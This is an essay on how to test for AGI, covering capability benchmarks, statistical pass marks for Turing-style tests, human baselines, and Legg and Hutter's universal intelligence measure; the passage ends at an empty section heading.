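The protocol needs good tests of every faculty. Useful tests already exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world. When they announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues named the five faculties where the gap in testing was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. An accompanying competition on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science contests, offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these five. It ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

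Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, is a set of simple games described in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, one of its designers. In the farm games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Another model, Qwen3-30B, found a winning match on its third turn but kept trying the losing ones until about turn 13, when the game reversed which creatures were strong.

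These failures are revealing, but Turn Bench is not yet a good measure. Its human baseline was five people, who all found the games quite trivial. Its designer also doubts that the scores predict how well a model will do real work. zxsimon thinks a good test should either closely resemble the work or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and Turn Bench does neither.

Tests of metacognition have similar limits. In the entry described in *Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026), seven models each answered 100 items in three separate runs. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58 and the worst scored 0.30. These scores rank the models, but without people's scores on the same items, we can't tell whether 0.58 is above or below human level. Oliveira (2026) put another such test on Kaggle that spring and described it in *The Metacognitive Probe* as "not a validated metacognition scale".

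nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Most of the article is about a complaint from online commenters that an AI had obviously written another winning entry. Its only evidence is the comments, and an AI could write a good test anyway. The one-month schedule is a more serious problem. Entrants could invent a test of learning or attention in that time, but they would hardly have time to show that it measures learning or attention and to try it on a large, representative sample.

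In November 2026 DeepMind released its own benchmark on Kaggle. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as a reliability test with 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the prompts are simple, everyday questions that a model should answer correctly every time, not just once. An average score can hide inconsistency, since a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. The exam is useful, but it doesn't fill the gaps in learning or social cognition.

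### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues list tasks that well-educated people can usually do, so they don't need to recruit a sample of people for comparison. Anyone can give these tasks to an AI and grade its answers by hand. The researchers advise graders to reword the questions or use similar ones, in case the AI saw the originals in training. The tasks cover ten abilities, each worth up to ten points.

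| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, so neither could, for instance, remember what a user had told it the day before. In long-term memory retrieval, both got four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so the published scores leave out a year of progress.

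Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for its precise reference group, though it leaves unclear whether a system must do the tasks unprompted or only when asked. But the reference group is less precise than it looks. Sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of a constant in an integral. Many graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a college degree. Every well-educated adult meets the definition as worded, but many would probably score below 100% on the test.

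GPT-5's 57% is a share of what this idealised person can do. It doesn't show how far GPT-5 was behind an ordinary graduate, who might score 95% or 75%. The DeepMind protocol would measure that gap, at much greater expense. The two frameworks also differ somewhat in the abilities they include. Hendrycks and colleagues have no category for metacognition, and they spread social skills across several other abilities. They count speed as one of the abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

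### How an average hides a gap

A single total score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps a single number but combines the ability scores differently.

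The measure uses a family of averages. If a system has scores s₁ to sₙ on n abilities, its average with exponent p is

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, defined as a limit, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches −∞, the result approaches the system's lowest score.

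Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on one.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 | 82 |
| Geometric | (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10) | about 72 |
| Harmonic | 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) | 50 |

A system that scored 82 on everything would get 82 by all three methods, so only the arithmetic mean gives the two systems the same score. In the harmonic mean, the single weak ability adds 0.1 to the denominator, as much as the nine strong ones combined.

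Fourati avoids picking one value of p by taking the average of AGIₚ over every p from −1 to 1. The example system gets about 70 by this method, the same as one that scored 70 on everything. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (The GPT-5 figure comes from an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, with a total of 58% instead of 57%.)

These low figures depend heavily on how zeros are treated. Any zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with 10⁻⁶ and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39%. Nobody can measure a machine's memory precisely enough to choose between those two values. When Fourati raised GPT-5's long-term storage score from 0 to 30 and changed nothing else, the arithmetic mean rose only from 58% to 61%, but the coherence score more than doubled, to about 55%. Fourati takes such jumps as a sign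 that improving the weakest ability helps most, but they also show how much one badly measured ability can change the total.

The right value of p depends on how often strengths make up for weaknesses in practice. A person with a poor memory can keep a notebook, and a model can hold a whole set of documents in working memory instead of learning them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that the model's workaround fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still have to establish how weakness in each faculty affects real work.

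Fourati's own evidence is that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the puzzles' designers could have raised or lowered those scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the winning entry in a contest on the same benchmark scored 91.25%, which clearly does not mean that the entry had 91% of human abilities.

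### Building a human baseline

Many benchmarks have no human baseline, and those that have one often leave out the details that would make it meaningful. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language, and finds that only 49 include a human baseline. One of the 49 gives the screen resolution, and one gives a time limit, so for nearly all of them readers can't tell whether people had ten seconds per question or an hour.

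Samples of people are often tiny. Turn Bench had five people, and the visual exam on which Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% had three. If a machine beats all of ten randomly chosen people, a tester can be 95% confident only that it would beat about three quarters of the population. For the tester to be equally confident that the machine is above the 99th percentile, it would have to beat 299 people without losing to one. If each faculty took an hour to test, testing 300 people on all ten faculties would take 3,000 hours. The same people should take every test, since otherwise nobody can tell how uneven a real person's profile is.

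A small sample can be enough for a more modest claim. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, which was enough to establish that people without training can solve every task. But a machine that solves them all has matched the whole group, and may have done more than any one person in it could.

Participants also have to try. Suppose attentive people get 90% on a test with four options per question, but a fifth of the sample clicks at random to collect the fee and gets 25%. The average falls to 77%, and a machine that scores 80% appears to beat humans even though attentive people typically do better. Testers can pay bonuses for correct answers and include simple questions that catch people who aren't reading. They should decide beforehand whom to exclude, because removing people for low scores would raise the baseline artificially.

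The right comparison group depends on the claim. A model could draft a contract better than most adults but worse than most lawyers. A representative sample of people suits everyday abilities such as following a conversation or learning a new rule. For specialised work, "human level" normally means the level of people who do it for a living, which is why GDPval used experienced professionals. AGI covers both kinds of task, so a convincing test needs both baselines and has to report the results against each separately. Otherwise, a developer can choose whichever baseline is easier to beat.

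It is hard to test a machine and a person under equal conditions. If both get an hour, the machine may be able to attempt a problem hundreds of times, and if both get one attempt with no time limit, the person may take a week. Testers could set a limit that gives most people time to finish, and they could publish how long each side took. Reading also differs, because a language model receives text directly and a person has to see it. Burnell and colleagues ask only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

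Tools complicate the comparison in a similar way. A machine that can search the internet during a history test shows how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so they want people to have the same tools. People may also need practice or relevant experience for the comparison to be fair, because someone who has never written a program gains nothing from a programming tool.

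Testers can at least report what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for them to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the machine's. Developers without a human baseline should instead explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. None of these requirements is specific to chemistry or biology, so a test of AGI could adopt them unchanged.

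### When the machine beats everyone

A percentile scale based on people can't measure how far a machine surpasses the best person in the sample. Suppose one machine solves slightly more problems than the best of 500 people, and another solves twice as many. Both outperform everyone in the sample, so their percentiles are identical.

The top of the scale also depends on how many people take part. On an IQ-style scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people would typically score about 138 and the best of 10,000 about 158. A machine that scored 145 would beat everyone in most samples of 100, but in a sample of 10,000, more than a dozen people would probably beat it. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest category partly because it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is.

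They also warn that no practical sample will capture the full scope of human ability. A few hundred representative adults may not include a research mathematician, so a machine could score at the 99th percentile of that group in reasoning without showing that it can do a mathematician's job. Adding specialists makes it possible to measure higher levels of ability, but there are fewer specialists at each higher level, and eventually the machine outperforms them too.

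A test can run out of harder tasks, just as it can run out of people to compare the AI with. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special test setup, so a better model in the same setup could not score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately cap their scores. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, and a later model that proved new theorems would get the same ten. The cap stops exceptional mathematical ability from masking a bad memory, but it also means the score cannot measure further progress in mathematics.

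Harder tasks fix only part of the problem. If all 500 people score zero on them, a machine that solves one beats them all, and the human scores cannot show whether solving ten would be a small improvement or a huge one.

The ceiling has little effect on a yes-or-no verdict on AGI, which requires only that a machine cover the human range. It matters more for measuring progress, and machines reach it at different times in different faculties. A system might be at the top of the scale in reasoning but below the median in social cognition. Comparison with people would still be useful for measuring its social cognition, but for reasoning, testers would need a measure that doesn't depend on human scores or a way to compare machines directly with each other.

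## Choosing the judges, the length and the pass mark

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* recounts that the program posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language, and that interrogators had five minutes to question it. It convinced 33% of them, which was enough to pass the 30% mark but would have clearly failed a 50% mark. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent optimist about AI, chatted with the program and found that it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word.

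Anyone building a Turing-style test for AGI must choose the judges, the length and the pass mark. The two most detailed protocols so far come from a bet and a forecasting question, probably because people who stake money or reputation on an outcome have to agree beforehand on how to decide it.

### Two detailed protocols

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil, Kapor (or people standing in for them) and a third member whose view falls between theirs.

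The second protocol is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on a forecasting site. "Informed" means everyone involved knows AI well, and "adversarial" means the judges do their best to identify the machine while the human witnesses do their best to prove they are human.

| | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Each judge interviews each candidate for two hours | At least two consecutive hours |
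| Judges | Three, whom the committee selects | Any number, all with expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails |
| Human witnesses | Three, unknown to the judges | Any number, with the same expertise as the judges |
| Medium | Text messages | Any, as long as it allows natural language |
| Pass mark | At least two judges call the machine human, and its median rank for humanness is at least equal to that of two of the three people | At least 50% of judges rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses |
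| Who decides | The committee | Metaculus administrators, from a credible published report |

The ranking in the wager prevents an easy pass. A judge may call all four candidates human, so three trusting judges would let any machine meet the first condition. But judges must also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), which forces them to compare the machine with the people.

However, the wager's rules require at least three trials per session without specifying how many the machine must pass. Suppose the judges can't distinguish the machine from the people, so each ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. Without ties, exactly two of the four candidates would have a high enough median rank. Ties count in the machine's favour and raise the average number of such candidates to 2.25, so the machine passes a trial with probability 2.25/4,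 or about 56%. Over three independent trials, it wins the session 92% of the time if one pass is enough, but only 18% of the time if it has to pass all three.

Metaculus sets severe test conditions but a lenient pass mark. With five human witnesses, the machine passes if at least half the judges pick one of the humans as their best guess for the impostor. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine one time in six, so the machine can pass even if judges identify it three times as often as chance. With only one human witness, the same rule requires at least half the judges to find the machine more human than that person, which is much harder. The rules also set no minimum number of judges. A test with two judges would satisfy the wording, and the machine would pass if one of them guessed wrong, though the administrators could reject such a test as badly designed.

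No AI had passed under either protocol when last checked. The page for the wager, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), listed no winner in April 2026. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett, 2020). The adversarial question was also unresolved that month, with a median forecast of 10 May 2029. *AGI When?*, a Manifold prediction market that refers traders to both protocols, was still open in May 2026.

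These forecasts partly depend on whether anyone will organise the test. The wager provides for a final session in 2029, but nobody is obliged to assemble the experts that Metaculus requires, so a machine could be good enough to pass for years before anyone tests it.

### Lay or expert judges

Kapor and Kurzweil, who bet on whether a machine could pass, both assumed a skilled judge. Kurzweil's case for the test begins with a "competent" judge, and Kapor's case against the machine relies on a smart one "bent on exposing it". Kapor thought that people learn most of what they know from experience and never write it down, so a machine that learned from books would lack this tacit knowledge. Yet the wager's rules require no expertise from the judges and leave the choice to the committee's best judgement.

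The lay judges in the San Diego experiments did worst when they asked about human experiences, which gives Kapor's argument little support. Better interrogators might still find gaps in a machine's tacit knowledge. Knowing about language models didn't help Jones and Bergen's interrogators, but someone who has read about chatbots isn't necessarily an expert on how they fail.

Daniel Dennett thought it essential that judges be free to ask anything. In a 1985 essay, he called the unrestricted version of Turing's test "the only test that is of any theoretical interest at all". He argued that people underestimate how much a machine needs to know because they forget that a judge may ask bizarre questions. He also warned that weakened versions of the test were everywhere and that people who relied on them would overestimate machines.

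Dennett's argument for an unrestricted test depends more on unpredictable questions than on unlimited time, which no real test can offer. A judge learns more about a system's generality from an hour of questions on any subject than from a week of conversation about Shakespeare. Restricted contests can still be informative in other ways. In a later foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), Dennett wrote that they had "driven important and unanticipated observations into the light".

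A test for AGI needs experts in how AI systems fail and experts in the subject being tested. AI specialists can look for a missing ability, for example by changing one detail of a familiar puzzle to see whether the machine still gives the usual answer. Subject experts must assess the results, since an AI specialist may not notice that a legal argument relies on a repealed law. Lay judges are still useful for setting everyday tasks, and they are the right judges for testing whether a machine can fool ordinary people.

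AI systems can also serve as judges, and *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used ten of them. AI judges are cheap enough to use in thousands of games, but one that detects machine writing from word frequencies would be no help in deciding whether an engineering plan is sound.

### Minutes or hours

Five minutes became the conventional length because Turing used it in his forecast, though he never argued that it was enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil doubted that even fifteen minutes would be enough. Language models have since passed tests of both lengths.

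It is unclear how much extra time helps interrogators. Jones and Bergen compared accuracy with game length in the five-minute experiment, where interrogators could stop early. Longer games went with better accuracy against Llama 3.1 but worse accuracy against ELIZA, probably because interrogators who spotted ELIZA quickly stopped early, so the longer games included more of those who were unsure. In the fifteen-minute experiment nobody could stop early, and the number of messages made no detectable difference to accuracy.

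A two-hour conversation would test abilities that a fifteen-minute one barely tests. Kurzweil pointed out that a machine has to invent a human life story and keep it consistent, which most people would also find hard. Only a machine pretending to be human has this problem. In a test for AGI, the judge could use the time to teach both witnesses an unfamiliar rule, move on to something else, and later set a problem that requires the rule. The judge could also ask for a plan, criticise it and see whether the revision is better.

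The same 620 hours of people's time would cover 155 two-hour sessions or 3,720 five-minute games, each with one interrogator and one human witness. The short games would give a much more precise estimate of the win rate. But if a machine's weaknesses appear only after an hour, no number of five-minute games will reveal them, so the length should depend on the work being tested.

### Text, software and pay

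The wager allows only text. Judges can partly get round this, for instance by describing a grid of coloured squares and asking the witness to complete the pattern, but this is tedious and tests little of what people do with their eyes. If the definition of AGI includes visual and auditory abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does, judges need to be able to send pictures and recordings. The witnesses can still reply in text, as in the call-centre example.

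Testers also have to freeze the machine's software before the first session. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so a result applies to a particular model with a particular prompt and set of tools. If the developer changes the prompt halfway through, the earlier and later games test different systems.

The test also needs rules about what software people can use. The 2002 wager excludes anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even if that machine is an external computer. This rule matters more now, because a human witness can paste the judge's question into a chatbot and send back the answer, leaving the judge to compare two machines. Banning all computers would be too strict for a test of office work. A practical rule would give both sides the same ordinary software but forbid people to use AI, with someone supervising them.

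Human witnesses who don't try will make the machine look better. Suppose a machine wins only 40% of games against people who make an effort, but 80% against the quarter of witnesses who send one-word replies. Its overall win rate is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%, and it appears to match people. In San Diego the undergraduates got course credit and the Prolific participants got a flat payment, so neither group earned more by winning. A bonus for winning would help in a game of imitation, but in a test for AGI the bonus should reward good work, because a witness paid to seem human might add jokes and spelling mistakes to a report.

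### How too few games produce a pass

Many testers pass a machine if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A machine can meet this standard either because it is about as good as a person or because there were too few games to tell. The result is therefore weak evidence of equality unless the experiment was large enough to find a difference that mattered.

Suppose a machine's true win rate is 40%, so that interrogators choose the person in 60% of games. With 20 games, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level has about an 87% chance of failing to detect that the win rate is below 50%. That chance falls to 38% with 100 games and to less than 1% with 400. A developer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to run a small experiment.

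Including ELIZA, as Jones and Bergen did, shows that interrogators can detect a weak machine. But an experiment large enough to detect ELIZA can still be too small to detect a win rate of 40%.

For example, Llama 3.1 with the persona prompt won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates (45.4%), which is not significantly below 50%. The 90% confidence interval, a range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 37.5% to 53.3%. The model may have seemed slightly more human than the human witnesses, or it may have been losing more than 60% of the time, so these games don't show that its true win rate was within ten points of 50%.

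### A test that requires evidence of equality

Drug researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper treatment is about as good as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the cheaper treatment is good enough. They first choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and then have to show that the true shortfall is smaller.

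With a margin of ten points, the tester assumes that the machine's true win rate is 40% or less unless the results reject that assumption. In practice, the machine passes only if the bottom of the 90% interval is above 40%. A machine with a true win rate of 40% then has at most about a 5% chance of passing, however many games it plays. Small experiments now hurt the developer, because a machine that truly matches people would pass only 13% of the time with 20 games, compared with 62% with 100 and 99% with 400.

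To give an equally matched machine an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 155 games.

The first number in the brackets comes from the 5% risk of a false pass and the second from the 80% chance of a deserved pass. The margin, 0.10, is squared, so halving it to five points quadruples the requirement to about 619 games. A machine slightly below parity also needs more games. If its true rate were 48%, it would need about 240 games to show with the same reliability that it is within ten points of parity.

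The same method works when judges pick the better answer instead of the more human witness. With a ten-point margin, a machine can then pass even if the person does better work in nearly 60% of sessions. Some people will find that too generous. Testers should set the margin, with a reason for it, before seeing any results.

### One set of games, three verdicts

The table applies three different marks to Jones and Bergen's counts. The intervals use the standard normal approximation and treat the games as independent.

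| Machine and interrogators | Wins | 90% interval | Won at least 30% | Not significantly below 50% | Shown to be above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, undergraduates | 74 of 107 | 62–77% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 with persona, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 49–62% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 with persona, undergraduates | 49 of 108 | 37–53% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt, Prolific | 33 of 70 | 37–57% | Yes | Yes | No |
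| GPT-4.5, basic prompt, Prolific | 32 of 76 | 33–51% | Yes | Yes | No |
| ELIZA, Prolific | 20 of 73 | 19–36% | No | No | No |

Some language models still pass under the stricter test. GPT-4.5 with its persona does so easily, and so does Llama 3.1 in the fifteen-minute games. The two results with the basic prompt no longer count as passes. GPT-4.5's is especially weak, since it is compatible with a true win rate of 33%.

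A pass mark of 30%, which people take from Turing's forecast, would make the test almost worthless. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games (27.4%) against Prolific participants, so two more wins would have taken it to 30%. A machine with a true win rate of 25% would win at least 22 of 73 games about one time in five. If a tester required only that a machine be "not significantly below 30%", ELIZA would pass.

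### What 155 sessions cost

If each two-hour session needs one interrogator and one human witness, 155 sessions take 620 person-hours. At $47 an hour, the rate used for the call-centre example, that costs about $29,000, although AI experts would probably charge more. A five-point margin raises the total to 2,476 person-hours. These figures exclude recruiting, preparing tasks and checking for cheating.

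The wager takes more time per verdict because every judge also interviews three people. One trial takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 of the human witnesses', and produces three verdicts on the machine. Three trials would take 126 person-hours and produce nine. Nine verdicts may be enough to settle a bet between two people who have agreed to accept the outcome, but they can't establish whether a machine is within ten points of parity.

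Even 155 sessions are enough only if they are independent. Sessions with the same judge may not be, because some judges are much better than others and a judge who notices one of the machine's habits can use it again in the next session. If each judge conducts m sessions and any two verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of r, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many sessions. With five sessions per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs 217 sessions instead of 155. If three judges shared 155 sessions at the same correlation, those sessions would provide only as much information as about 25 independent ones.

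Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment mostly avoided this problem for interrogators, because each one met Llama 3.1 with its persona only once. But every participant also served as a human witness in four games, some of which may have been against the same model. A witness who comes across as robotic can lose all four games, which makes the model look more convincing than it is. A tester who can run 155 sessions should therefore try to recruit 155 judges and 155 human witnesses, and use each person once.

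## Scoring against a mathematical standard instead of people

A win rate against people can't show how far a machine surpasses the best of them. IQ scores have the same limit, because they only rank a person within a group. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) argues that such a scale would be especially bad for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group changes whenever somebody builds a new one. The paper proposes an absolute measure, which doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. This measure adds up the rewards a system could earn in every environment a computer can simulate. Other researchers have proposed measuring how well a system predicts text.

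### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter first defined intelligence informally as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons, and the environment is whatever the agent interacts with. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody explains the task, so the agent has to work it out from the rewards. The drawback is that a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't solve the task or that it never found out what the task was.

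In one example, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward for being right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. An agent that notices this and switches to guessing two will do much better than an agent that doesn't.

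The measure also has to combine early and late rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a time limit that would decide such cases, so they let each environment's rewards come early or late, as long as the total never exceeds 1.

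### Why simple environments count more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. When a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

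Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures how simple something is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The abstract computer that runs these programs is called the reference machine. An environment's weight is 2^−K, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight.

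The full formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low by this measure, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue would get little reward in the others. It would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations. That ranking is sensible for a measure of generality, but it also means that skill at any complicated task hardly affects the score. If the shortest description of a tax adviser's job took 1,000 bits, doing the job perfectly would add at most 2^(−1000), a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before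 the first nonzero digit.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

### Why nobody can calculate it

An environment's K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so a tester who finds one program has to rule out every shorter one. Some shorter programs will run for a long time without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. A tester who finds a 50-bit program therefore knows that K is at most 50, but usually can't rule out something shorter. Even if the tester knew every K, they would still have to add up scores from infinitely many environments, each with an unlimited future.

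Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, and that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare it with randomness. A sequence is random, roughly speaking, if it contains no regularity that a computer could exploit, and nobody can check for every regularity. Statisticians run a set of tests and accept that a sequence that passes them all may still contain a pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that met the definition. This is a good defence of an ideal that no one can compute, but it leaves open whether any feasible test comes close to it.

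### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so K depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter call it "nearly independent" of that choice. Any universal machine can run a translator that lets it imitate any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. A ten-bit translator makes no practical difference to the complexity of a million-bit string, but ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. The score depends mainly on the simplest environments, where a change of a few bits matters most.

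Suppose three environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 on one machine, and another machine reverses the order.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525 and B scores 0.35. On the second machine, the same two agents score 0.2625 and 0.4625, so B ranks higher.

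Including all the other environments wouldn't change which agent ranks higher on either machine. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, and these three account for 7/8. The infinitely many others can therefore add at most 0.125 to either agent's score, which is less than the lead on either machine.

In 2015 Marcus Hutter, one of the measure's two inventors, and Jan Leike proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, however foolish, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also proved that an AIXI agent built around one reference machine can score close to the minimum when tested with another. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

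For example, someone could design a reference machine whose one-bit program describes an environment that gives full reward to an agent that never does anything and no reward to an agent that acts. That environment has a weight of 1/2, and the designer can assign the other short programs to slight variations on it. An agent that does nothing then gets nearly the maximum score, while a brilliant agent that tries things out gets almost zero.

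Whether a machine counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, because the language affects the length of the description. This undermines the usual reply that the machine just described is absurd and that testers should use a simple, natural one. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to remove this dependence by treating a computer as unnatural if it is hard to imitate on other computers. He proved that the method gives no well-defined answer when applied to all computers.

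Still, a tester doesn't need a uniquely correct reference machine. If the tester chooses a small, ordinary programming language as the reference machine before seeing the agents, nobody can rig the weights in favour of one of them. The tester can also repeat the calculation with several languages to see whether the ranking changes. Leike and Hutter's result shows that the score isn't objective in the way that a length or a mass is. But every broad test has the problem of choosing weights, and publishing the reference machine at least specifies them exactly.

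### Three attempts at a practical test

José Hernández-Orallo began building tests from the same mathematics before universal intelligence was defined. His C-test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter sequences to continue. One easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two sequences alternate and the answer is g. The questions look like those in an IQ test, but he calculated their difficulty instead of trying them out on people. To make the calculation possible, he replaced K with a version that also counts a program's running time. People's results on the C-test correlated with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, so the calculated difficulty corresponded to something psychologists recognise. But the C-test covers only one kind of puzzle and doesn't let the candidate act on anything, so a specialised program could do well at it.

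The "anytime" test that Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed in 2010 uses interactive environments. They measured each environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its running time, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30. To exclude environments that would reveal little about the agent, they required that its actions always be able to affect its rewards, which rules out worlds where one early mistake is fatal. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent acting at random should average zero.

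The test starts with very simple environments and little time. It moves to more complex ones when the agent does well and back to simpler ones when the agent does badly. The tester can stop at any point and get an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. In principle, the test works for a slow animal as well as a fast program. Adjusting the difficulty also reduces the influence of the few simplest environments, since a capable agent soon moves to harder ones.

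In 2011, Shane Legg and Joel Veness estimated something close to universal intelligence by averaging an agent's reward over many environments, each a random program in a tiny programming language. If every bit is random, a particular program of length n comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear more often without anyone having to calculate K. A limit on computing steps cut off programs that ran too long. They tested several learning programs, and the ranking was reasonable. An agent that only tracked which action had the highest average reward did worse than more flexible learners, and a rough approximation of AIXI did best. This shows that the measure can rank small learning programs, but the experiment did not include people.

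### Twenty people and a simple algorithm

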